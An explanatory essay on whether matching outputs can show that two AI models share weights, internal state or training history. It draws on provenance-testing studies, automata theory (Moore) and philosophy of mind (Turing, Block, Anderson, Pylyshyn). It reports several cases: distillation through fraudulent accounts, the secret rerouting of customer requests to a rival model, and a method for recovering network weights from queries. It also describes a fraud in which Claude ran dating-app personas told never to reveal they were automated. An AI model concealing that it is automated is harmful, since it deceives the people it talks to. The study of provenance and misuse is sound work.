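# Whether behavioural similarity between two AI systems can establish a shared history or internal state

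## What is meant by behaviour, internal state and history

Chatbots built on large language models often give similar and sometimes identical answers to open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. Qwen-max and qwen-plus, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the same reply: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Alibaba may have made one model from the other, or trained both on the same advertising copy. Or the phrase may be what most models produce when asked for a self-help motto. Some link between these two models is likely because they share a maker, but Jiang and colleagues also found shared phrases in advertising copy for iPhone cases written by DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose makers are competitors. They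 mention shared data pipelines and model-written training text as possible causes, but don't reach a conclusion.

What a behavioural match between two systems reveals depends on whether the question is about their behaviour, internal state or history. Behaviour is what a system outputs in response to inputs. Internal state is what is inside the system, which can mean several things set out below. History, or provenance, is how the system came to be: its starting point, training data, training steps and any later changes. An ordinary user can observe only behaviour, and it is difficult to infer the other two from it.

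### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine what the function computes. Before training, the weights have random values, called the initialisation, and two developers who start separately will practically never draw the same one.

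Training usually has two stages, which Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. In pretraining, the network predicts missing or next words in books, articles and websites, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right word becomes more probable. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which may cover polite conversation, code or the model's own name. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so many developers make a derived model by fine-tuning weights that someone else has published.

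Behaviour can also be passed on through distillation, in which a developer collects the replies of a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, and need not share any of its weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

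The finished model generates text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks at random, favouring more probable tokens, so one model can give different answers to the same question. A single matching reply is therefore weak evidence of how either model usually answers, which is why researchers sample many replies. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 from each model for each question.

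### Similarity and equivalence

Behavioural similarity is agreement between two systems on the inputs that someone tried. Behavioural equivalence is agreement on every possible input, which for systems that sample their replies means the same probability for every reply to every prompt. Nobody can observe equivalence directly with a finite test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> prompts exactly ten tokens long.

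The similarity measured between two models also depends heavily on the questions used. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, compared the model Qwen-2.5-7B with a fine-tuned relative and with Qwen3-1.7B, which they class as unrelated although the same company made it. On 40 multiple-choice questions drawn at random, the relative chose the same option as the original on 32 and the unrelated model on 21. The researchers then picked 40 questions on which the original consistently gave the same wrong answer and an unrelated model rarely reproduced it. On these questions, the same relative matched the original on 39 and the same unrelated model on 10.

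Some prompts give almost no information about whether two models share a history. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, avoid prompts such as "To be or not to" because nearly any model will continue with "be".

Even if two systems gave the same output on every input, their weights could differ. Reordering the intermediate units in one layer of a network, along with each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, changes the stored table of weights, but Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) show in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that the output stays the same on every input.

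### Three senses of internal state

"Internal state" can refer to a system's weights, which are the same for every conversation and every user of that model. It can also refer to the activations, the intermediate values the network computes while processing a particular input. Or it can refer to the text the system is currently processing, which consists of the conversation so far and any instructions from the service's operator, called the system prompt. Users often cannot see the system prompt. The weights and the text together determine the activations, apart from small rounding differences.

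Two AI systems can share a training history and give the same answer while their internal states differ. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud in which an app studio used the model Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps over two weeks in April 2026. The personas had hidden instructions never to disclose that they were automated. Suppose that two of them ran on the same version of Claude, one with instructions describing a nurse in Ohio and the other a pilot in Texas. They would share every weight and their entire training history, but their instructions would differ, and so would the activations computed from those instructions. Both would still answer "56" if asked what seven times eight is, though they would give different answers about their jobs.

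Hidden instructions also make models harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues address this by distinguishing a model from a "model instance", which is a model plus the settings under which a service runs it. They count two instances as related whenever their underlying models are related. The undated blog post *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports a survey of the names that 102 models gave for themselves. Its author excluded 25 further models because every available provider inserted hidden instructions.

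### Seven explanations of likeness

The simplest explanation is that both systems run the same weights, as when two websites offer one downloaded model under different brand names.

One model may instead derive from the other, or both may derive from a common base. For example, Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. Models related in this way can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two Llama models, one of them built on a model closely related to the other, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

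Distillation can make two models behave alike even if they share no weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models.

Two models can share training text without any contact between their developers. When Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, iFlytek denied having rebranded ChatGPT and pointed to comparable training data, including public text containing OpenAI links (recounted by Li and colleagues). Public text also includes text that chatbots wrote, so one model's phrases can reach another without anyone trying to distil it. Even a small amount of training text can affect a model's behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines Tülu 3, a model from the research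 institute Ai2. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 prompts in its training data concerned the model's identity, but they were enough to make Tülu 3 sometimes attribute other companies' models to Ai2.

Two systems may also reach the same solution independently. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two independent medical diagnosis models, which may give similar answers because medicine constrains them both. Independent systems can also make the same errors, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study attributes this to shared misconceptions, often involving an attractive wrong option, though training on the same text could produce the same pattern.

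Instructed imitation happens while the system is in use. For example, an operator can write "You are Claude, made by Anthropic" into the hidden instructions of a different model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) similarly manipulated which model GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash identified as, to test how this affected their answers.

Finally, a service may secretly route questions to another system. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how a provider could use a substitute for just a fraction of requests, and no single response would reveal this. Rerouted requests often go to a cheaper model to save money, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider might also redirect requests when the advertised model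 is overloaded.

The seven explanations differ in how much history they imply.

| Explanation | Shared history | What the two systems have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Complete | Initialisation, training data and every training step |
| Derivation or common base | Up to the point where they split | Initialisation and early training, usually all of pretraining |
| Distillation | Through outputs | The teacher's replies form part of the student's training data |
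| Shared training text | Partial | Some data; neither model need descend from the other |
| Separate arrival | None needed | The problem, and whatever makes one answer attractive |
| Instructed imitation | None needed | A description of the imitated system, in the instructions or in the imitator's training text |
| Routing | None needed between the two advertised models | One system wrote both answers |

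Several explanations can be true at once. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot also saved some of the forwarded exchanges and trained on them, which would be both routing and distillation. A single observation can also fit several explanations. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports that more than a third of the 102 models surveyed gave another model's name at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, gave its name as ChatGPT on one prompt and named DeepSeek as its developer on another. According to the post, this probably has several causes, which may differ from model to model. One is training on another model's outputs. Another, which mattered most for early models, is that ChatGPT was their only evidence of what a real AI assistant is supposed to be like. The dispute over Moonshot's model Kimi K3 involves the same ambiguity. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts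 blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers challenged American officials' claims of distillation.

### Access and statistical tests

How well an investigator can separate these explanations depends first on access. An investigator with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. One with white-box access has the model's weights, and can compare them directly with another model's and record activations. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, but the makers of most leading commercial models do not, so outsiders usually have only the replies.

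Similarity between replies has to be judged against a baseline, because any two competent models will agree to some extent. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. If two chatbots both make that comparison, it is therefore almost no evidence of a link between them.

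Nikolić and colleagues build this standard into a test of whether one model derives from another. They send the same *T* prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and compute μ, the share of prompts on which both produce the same next token. They repeat this with control models, which are known to be unrelated to the suspect, to get a baseline share μ<sub>i</sub> for each control. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to rule out, is that the possible parent agrees with the suspect no more than a control does (μ ≤ μ<sub>i</sub>). The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

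For example, suppose the possible parent matches the suspect on 60% of prompts and the best control matches on 50%. With 40 prompts, the standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the gap could easily be luck. With 1,000 prompts, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.000003. Many researchers, including Nikolić and colleagues, conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive, which here means declaring two unrelated models related.

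That 5% accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. If the investigator compares two independent medical models and uses general-purpose chatbots as controls, the medical models will agree far more than the baseline, and adding prompts will only make the false conclusion that they are related look more certain. A p-value of 0.05 means that data at least this extreme would occur 5% of the time if the models were unrelated, not that there is a 5% probability that they are unrelated. Comparing two hypotheses requires a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one than under the other.

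Whether two models count as related also depends on the test's null hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues compare weights, and their null hypothesis is that the two models began from independent random initialisations. They count such models as independent even if both learned from the same data or one was distilled from the other. A student model that started from its own random weights and learned from a teacher's replies could therefore count as related to the teacher in a test on outputs and independent in a test on weights, without either test being wrong.

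## The view that identical behaviour means identical internal state

If two systems gave the same answer to every question anyone could ask, many people would conclude that the same thing was going on inside them. Philosophers defended versions of this conclusion in the 1940s, and in 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved one for simple machines. These versions differ in what they count as an internal state.

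### Turing and the behaviourists

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

Turing defended the imitation game by comparing it to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has only memorised it. In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if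 the answers stayed this good, few people would dismiss them as a trick. His argument depends on the examiner being free to base each question on the last answer, because a machine with only a short list of memorised phrases could not answer such questions.

Turing would infer from such a conversation that the machine deserves the same credit for thinking that people give one another, but not that it works as a person does, since he allowed that a machine might think very differently. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed could mimic any machine with a finite number of distinct states so well that no interrogator could tell them apart. He also pointed out that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine makes random choices, because one that reads off the digits of π would look much the same.

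According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, analytical behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle held that ascribing a belief to someone describes what that person would do in various situations and makes no claim about an internal condition. If they are right, two systems that would behave identically in every situation have the same beliefs. The view is attractive partly because people seem to learn words such as "believe" and "want" from how others behave. A more modest behaviourism holds only that nobody can know that two states of mind differ unless the difference affects behaviour. That is plausible for people, but an investigator who has the weights of two models can find internal differences between them without seeing any in their replies.

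Critics raised two main objections to the analytical version. One is that the definitions are circular. Believing that you have a dental appointment at 2 p.m. makes you turn up then only if you want to keep it, and wanting is another mental state. The other is that a skilled actor can behave as if in pain without feeling any, while someone in real pain can hide it. A chatbot told to imitate another raises a similar difficulty. A behaviourist can reply that the actor and the sufferer would behave differently in some situation, perhaps after the play ends. But this reply depends on how they would behave in every possible situation, including those nobody has tried.

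Behaviourists define mental states without mentioning anything inside the system, so even if they were right, identical behaviour would not show that two systems have the same weights or activations.

### Functionalism

Functionalists brought internal states back into the definition of a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains that they define a mental state by its causal role. In a deliberately simple example, pain is the state that injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause wincing, anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the state to stop. On this view the material does not matter, so a silicon machine with a state that played that role would be in pain.

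Hilary Putnam's version, from the 1960s, describes a mind by a machine table. For each combination of state and input, the table lists the next state and the output. Putnam preferred tables that give probabilities for the next state and output, which also suit a chatbot that samples its replies. The table removes the circularity in the behaviourists' definitions by defining mental states together. For example, believing that it will rain becomes a state that leads someone to take an umbrella if they are also in the state of wanting to stay dry.

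Each entry in a machine table describes the condition of the whole system, but a person can be thirsty and in pain at once. In 1972, David Lewis proposed a more flexible method, which is to collect all of a theory's claims about how pain, beliefs and desires cause one another and cause behaviour, replace each mental term with a variable (*x*, *y*, *z*), and assert that some set of states fits the resulting description. A system that contains such a set has those mental states.

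A functionalist would infer that two systems with the same internal organisation have the same mental states, even if one is a brain and the other a computer. Identical outputs don't justify that inference, because two programs can produce them through different intermediate steps. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that looks up every reply in a table. To argue from outputs to mental states, a functionalist would first have to show that only one organisation could produce those outputs. Automata theory, the mathematics of abstract machines, has a theorem that comes close to showing this.

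### Moore's theorem and the smallest machine

One of Turing's examples shows how a sequence of outputs can reveal a hidden state that a single output leaves uncertain. A wheel has three positions and clicks round to the next one every second, unless someone holds it with a lever. A lamp lights in only one position, and an observer can see only the lamp. When the lamp is dark, the wheel could be in either of two positions. If the observer lets the wheel click once and the lamp lights, the wheel was one click away from the lit position. If the lamp stays dark, the wheel was two clicks away.

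Moore's "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) describes thought experiments on machines with a finite number of states. Each state shows an output, and the current state and the next input together determine the next state. The experimenter can choose inputs and read outputs but cannot open the machine. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of outputs from both.

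A parity checker reads a string of 0s and 1s and shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It needs two states, Even and Odd. A 1 switches its state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. A different machine counts the 1s from zero to three and then returns to zero, but shows only whether the count is even or odd.

| State of the counter | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
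|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | even | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | odd | 3 | 0 |

The search for equivalent states in the counter starts by grouping states that show the same output, which gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. If any input sends two members of one group to different groups, they must be separated and the check repeated. A 1 sends states 0 and 2 to 1 and 3, which share a group, and sends states 1 and 3 to 2 and 0, which also share a group. A 0 leaves every state unchanged. Neither group needs splitting, so no sequence of inputs can distinguish 0 from 2, or 1 from 3. Merging each group into a single state produces the parity checker, which has two states, with a 1 switching between them and a 0 changing nothing.

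Moore proved that every machine reduces in this way to a smallest machine with the same behaviour, unique apart from the names of its states, provided that some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. Suppose that two smallest machines, A and B, behave identically. If both receive the same inputs, each state that A reaches can be paired with the state that B is in at that moment. Paired states must be equivalent, since otherwise some further inputs would produce different outputs. If one state of A had two partners in B, those partners would be equivalent to each other, and merging them would give a smaller machine with the same behaviour, which contradicts the assumption that B is smallest. The same holds with A and B exchanged, so the pairing is one to one and the machines differ only in the names of their states.

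The best formal support for the view is that any machine that correctly reports whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s, whatever it is made of, must have at least two distinguishable states and switch between them at each 1. But its behaviour does not reveal whether it has more than two. If the machine keeps a count of the 1s and shows "even", nobody outside can tell from that whether the count is 0 or 2.

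The hidden difference can matter later. Suppose an engineer adds a light to the counter that comes on when the count is 3. The first grouping by output is now {0, 2}, {1} and {3}. After an input of 1, state 0 moves to 1 and state 2 moves to 3. Those states are now in different groups, so 0 and 2 must be separated too, and all four states become distinguishable. The engineer could not connect the same light to the two-state parity checker, because it has no count to display. Two systems can thus be equivalent until someone tries to make the same change to both, which for AI models might be fine-tuning.

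Moore's definition also applies to a chatbot in a conversation. Two conversations leave a model in equivalent states if the model would give each possible continuation the same probability after either one. The invented nurse and pilot of the previous section are in different states by this test, since they would answer a question about their work differently. An instruction that never affected any reply would not change the functional state, even if it changed the activations.

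### The limits of finite experiments

The uniqueness theorem assumes complete knowledge of a machine's behaviour, and Moore proved that no finite experiment can provide it. For any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that would have given the same results but would behave differently under further testing. For example, someone could build a parity checker that counts its inputs, reports correctly for the first 1,000 symbols and then reports the opposite. An experimenter who stops at 1,000 symbols cannot distinguish it from an ordinary parity checker. Testing several copies does not help, because the machine could be built to switch after more symbols than any copy receives.

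If two machines are known to have at most *n* states each, any difference between them will show up on some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs. For machines with at most four states that read 0s and 1s, an experimenter can therefore try all 128 strings of seven symbols, restarting both machines each time, and be certain of the result. Real computers have far too many states for this. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2<sup>165,000</sup>.

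Moore also proved that some machines never reveal which state they started in, even though the experimenter has a complete description of the machine and no two of its states are equivalent. His proof used a four-state machine like this one:

| State | Lamp | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dark | D | C |
| B | dark | A | C |
| C | dark | D | D |
| D | lit | B | B |

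An input of 0 distinguishes A from B, because A moves to the lit state and B does not. An input of 1 distinguishes A from C, because C moves to the lit state and A does not. But if the machine starts in A and the experimenter tries 0 first, it moves to D, as it would have from C. If the experimenter tries 1 first, it moves to C, as it would have from B. Either way, A and the remaining alternative lead to the same state, so no later input can show which of them the machine started in.

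With two copies in the same starting state, the experimenter could input 0 to one and 1 to the other. Chatbot users can often do something similar by starting several conversations with the same text, so being limited to one copy is less of a problem for them than being unable to test every input.

### When behaviour determines a network's weights

Moore's theorem concerns states, but an outside observer may also want to know a network's weights. The function a network computes never fully determines its weights, because neurons (the intermediate units in a layer) can be reordered, as mentioned earlier. Many networks also allow rescaling. In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum, passes it on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 2 through a weight of 3 and sends its result onward through a weight of 4. It contributes 2 × 3 × 4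 = 24. Doubling the incoming weight to 6 and halving the outgoing weight to 2 gives 24 again. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering works for any type of neuron, while rescaling fails for types such as tanh, which bend the weighted sum into a smooth S-shaped curve.

Mathematicians have therefore asked whether a network's function determines its weights apart from these harmless changes. Charles Fefferman gave conditions in 1994 under which it does for tanh networks, and under which it also determines the number and size of the layers. (For tanh, the harmless changes are reordering and flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron.)

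*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows how to recover the weights of many ReLU networks by sending them inputs and reading the outputs. The output of such a network changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, which changes the rate. For a network with two inputs, the points where a first-layer neuron switches form a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and the line's equation gives the neuron's weights, up to scale. The line for a second-layer neuron bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line, because the first-layer neuron's signal switches on or off there. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons.

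The algorithm searches along straight lines through the space of inputs for points where the output's rate of change jumps. It fits a flat surface to the jumps around each point, then tests whether the surface stays flat far away. The surface belongs to the first layer if it stays flat and to a later layer if it bends.

Rolnick and Körding tried the method on small networks, some with random weights and others trained to recognise handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. They very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and recovered most of the second layer of two-layer networks. The number of queries needed to recover the first layer grew in proportion to the number of neurons in it.

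Their proof requires that every switch visibly changes how the output varies, and that the switching surfaces of connected neurons cross. Some networks don't meet these conditions. For instance, if one neuron is off whenever another is on, a small change to the weight between them may have no effect on any output. Rolnick and Körding showed that networks with these extra ambiguities are not vanishingly rare. The method also needs exact outputs, so a developer can defeat it by adding noise.

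Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied whether a network's function can determine its weights when no layer is wider than the one before it. For each such design, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes later work that gives conditions under which two ReLU networks that agree on only part of the input space must have the same weights, again up to reordering and rescaling. An investigator who knew that those conditions held would not need to compare the networks on every input.

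*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extended the result to nearly all ReLU designs. If a design has at least two inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer, there is a region of possible weights where the function determines the weights, again up to reordering and rescaling. The "most" in the title refers to designs, and the theorem does not imply that most weight settings fall within such a region or that training leads there.

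They also found that a ReLU network with no redundant neurons can still have a continuous range of alternative weights that compute the same function, beyond those that rescaling produces. Removing a network's redundant parts therefore does not guarantee that its behaviour reveals its weights. By contrast, the behaviour of one of Moore's finite-state machines determines it completely, apart from labels, once it has no redundant states.

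The ambiguity is even greater in linear networks, whose neurons pass on their weighted sums unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that the weights and the hidden activations can both drift continuously while the output stays the same. The first layer can rotate the signals in any direction as long as the second layer reverses the rotation.

However, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves, under assumptions that rule out degenerate cases, that if two models are behaviourally equivalent, an invertible affine map relates their final-layer activations. Such a map can rotate, stretch, skew and shift the activations but loses no information, so anyone who knew the map could calculate one model's activations from the other's. The activations may still be quite different numbers, and the result does not extend to earlier layers.

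Large language models are mostly transformers, which combine ordinary layers with attention, which lets each token draw on the others. Researchers have begun to work out which changes to attention weights leave the function a transformer computes unchanged, but recovering the weights from a chatbot's replies is a separate problem. Rolnick and Körding's method requires freely chosen numerical inputs and exact numerical outputs, while a chatbot user types words and reads words chosen partly at random.

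### What complete testing would establish

If someone could verify that two chatbots were behaviourally equivalent, Moore's reasoning would show that their functional states matched. Any two conversations that were equivalent for one chatbot would be equivalent for the other, and anything that changed one's future replies would change the other's in the same way. This would satisfy a behaviourist, but a functionalist who cares about the steps between input and output would want to know more, since the parity checker and the counter also match in this sense. The weights would match, apart from harmless differences, only if the two networks had the same type of design and met the conditions for recovery.

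None of this would establish a shared history. An engineer might have made the parity checker by simplifying the counter, by copying another parity checker or by designing it from scratch, and the machine would be the same in each case. A machine's functional state doesn't even preserve most of its input history. The parity checker, for example, is in the same state after the string 11 as after 0000.

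Matching recovered weights would not show whether someone copied the original file or reconstructed the network, because Rolnick and Körding's method lets an outsider rebuild a suitable network from its outputs without the file or any of its training data. None of these theorems gives a baseline for how often separately made systems agree.

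## The view that identical outputs leave the inside and the past open

Other philosophers and psychologists have argued that matching outputs establish almost nothing else about two systems. The systems could reach the same answers by different internal steps, and even systems that are identical inside could have different histories. Ned Block made the best-known argument about internal steps, using the machine mentioned earlier that looks up every reply in a table. The usual example about history is Donald Davidson's story of a man created by a bolt of lightning.

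### Block's lookup table

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy edited the 1956 volume that contained Moore's theorems. In its preface they noted a weakness in Turing's test: a machine could in principle pass the test by storing a reply to everything an interrogator might type. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) built a full argument on such a machine.

Block first strengthened the behaviourist position he meant to attack. A behaviourist who defines intelligence by how a system tends to respond cannot easily account for paralysed people, who cannot respond, or clever people who play dumb. Block therefore let the behaviourist define it as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, which all of these people still have. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning thought.

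His argument starts from the fact that nobody can type more than a certain number of sentences in an hour. English has finitely many words, so only finitely many typed conversations can fit into an hour. A huge team of programmers with unlimited time could write out every such conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible, and store the list on tape.

When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

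If the programmers did their work properly, the machine can respond sensibly to anything, and the behaviourist has to call it intelligent. But it only matches sentences against a list. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and he credits any clever pun to the programmer who thought of it. He concludes that a capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

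The argument does not depend on the test lasting an hour, because the programmers could prepare a long enough list for a test of any fixed length. Block replied to the objection that a fair test would have no fixed length by saying that people cannot keep up a conversation forever either.

Block admitted that a sensible reply might not be the one a particular person would give. He suggested that the programmers could work from a theory of one person's psychology, such as his Aunt Bertha's, and store exactly what she would say. The machine and the aunt would then give the same replies in any hour-long conversation. By Moore's standard, nothing within that hour would distinguish their states. Anyone who shares Block's verdict on the machine must therefore think that Moore's standard leaves out something important about what happens inside a system.

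An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block cited an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical 20-word sentences, and arbitrarily assumed that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A smaller version of the machine stores a tree with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, the tree still needs about 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

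Block replied that his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and that a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He also thought that programmers might make the machine more feasible with a vocabulary of 850 words and a few conversational tricks, since real people also get bored and misread things. But he conceded that these measures only delay the explosion in the number of possible conversations.

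The reply succeeds against a definition of intelligence, but the size of the table matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what is inside an actual chatbot. A chatbot's weights fit on ordinary storage hardware, which cannot hold a reply to every possible prompt of even ten tokens, let alone 10<sup>750</sup> branches. If the chatbot responds sensibly to a wide range of prompts that nobody could have foreseen, it must work out its replies in some more compact way. So behaviour, together with a rough idea of the system's size, can rule out Block's machine, though it leaves many other designs possible.

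The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding this limit to the definition, so that a system counts as intelligent only if it produces its sensible replies without an exponentially growing search. Block answered that this gives up behaviourism, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argued against Block that the machine's use of language, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine never matched an intelligent speaker in the relevant respect.

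Block thought that some internal differences don't matter to intelligence. He imagined Martians who behave just as people do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He objected only to certain kinds of process, such as that of a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is just relaying each one's moves to the other. A company that secretly forwards its customers' questions to a competitor's chatbot misleads them in the same way.

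### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how people store mental images. Some thought people store something like a picture, an array of coloured points. Others thought people store propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as that two lines meet at a right angle. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the question. A theory of how people store information predicts no behaviour without a theory of the processes that use it, and a suitable choice of processes can make either format predict the same behaviour.

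For example, one calculator might multiply 7 by 8 directly, while another converts each number to its logarithm, adds the logarithms and converts the sum back. Both print 56, because the difference in their processes compensates for the difference in how they store the numbers.

Anderson proved a general version. He described a model of the mind by three processes: *E* encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, *T* transforms one representation into another, and *D* decodes a representation into a response. Suppose that a rival model uses a different kind of representation, and that *f* translates each representation in the original into the corresponding one in the rival. The rival will mimic the original if it encodes each stimulus as *f*(*E*(stimulus)) and uses these processes:

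*T*\*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*f*<sup>−1</sup>(*x*)))

*D*\*(*x*) = *D*(*f*<sup>−1</sup>(*x*))

Here *f*<sup>−1</sup> translates back into the original's format. If *T* turns *a* into *b*, then *T*\* turns *f*(*a*) into *f*(*b*), so the two models' states continue to correspond under *f* until the models give the same response. In the calculators, *f* is the logarithm and *T* is multiplication. *T*\* is therefore equivalent to addition, which is simpler than multiplication, even though the formula for *T*\* involves translating back, multiplying and translating again.

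The proof requires *f* to pair the representations one to one, and both *f* and its inverse must be computable. A format that loses distinctions in the original cannot meet this condition. Anderson thought pictures and propositions did meet it, since propositions can describe everything in a picture.

Anderson applied the proof to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. In Anderson's pictorial model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates the grid by a small angle at each step and compares the upright result with a stored letter. In his propositional model, the mind stores a list of lines, lengths and angles, and changes the number for the letter's orientation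 by the same small amount at each step. Both models take more steps for a more tilted letter, so both predict the longer times.

Anderson considered parsimony and efficiency as well as behaviour. A single format would be more parsimonious, since one set of laws could then cover words and pictures. Three formats would be more efficient, as in programming languages that have separate structures for lists, grids and strings of text. He thought such considerations might eventually show how many formats the mind uses, but not what the formats are like.

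Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. He held that differences in representation can produce qualitatively different performance, and that they apparently do for theories of imagery that use picture-like formats. This is a fair objection to applying the theorem to every pair of theories, but it does not affect pairs such as the two calculators, for which the function exists. Anderson replied to his critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

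### Weak and strong equivalence

Zenon Pylyshyn, another of those critics, thought Anderson had confused what a theory claims with how someone might test it. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) calls two systems weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if they also produce it with the same algorithm and data structures, which requires the same basic operations. The two calculators are only weakly equivalent. Whether a system adds logarithms is a question of fact, even if nobody has yet found a way to answer it.

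Pylyshyn also thought that psychologists had better evidence than Anderson allowed. Suppose two theories predict the same response times, but the first uses an equation added for the purpose, while the second derives them from the number of operations performed. Pylyshyn expected any working psychologist to prefer the second. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* reports that he regarded such evidence, about the relative complexity of tasks, as the main way to choose between rival computational theories.

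For example, one calculator might find 7 × 800 by adding 7 to itself 800 times, while another used long multiplication. Both would give 5,600, but if each operation took the same time, the first would take about 100 times as long to find 7 × 800 as 7 × 8, while the second would take only a little longer. Timing is therefore good evidence about procedure, but it is weaker when somebody has a reason to disguise the procedure, because an engineer could hide the difference by adding delays. Timing is also less useful for chatbots than for people, because a standard transformer uses the same number of layers for each token however hard the question is, and a busy server can slow down any reply.

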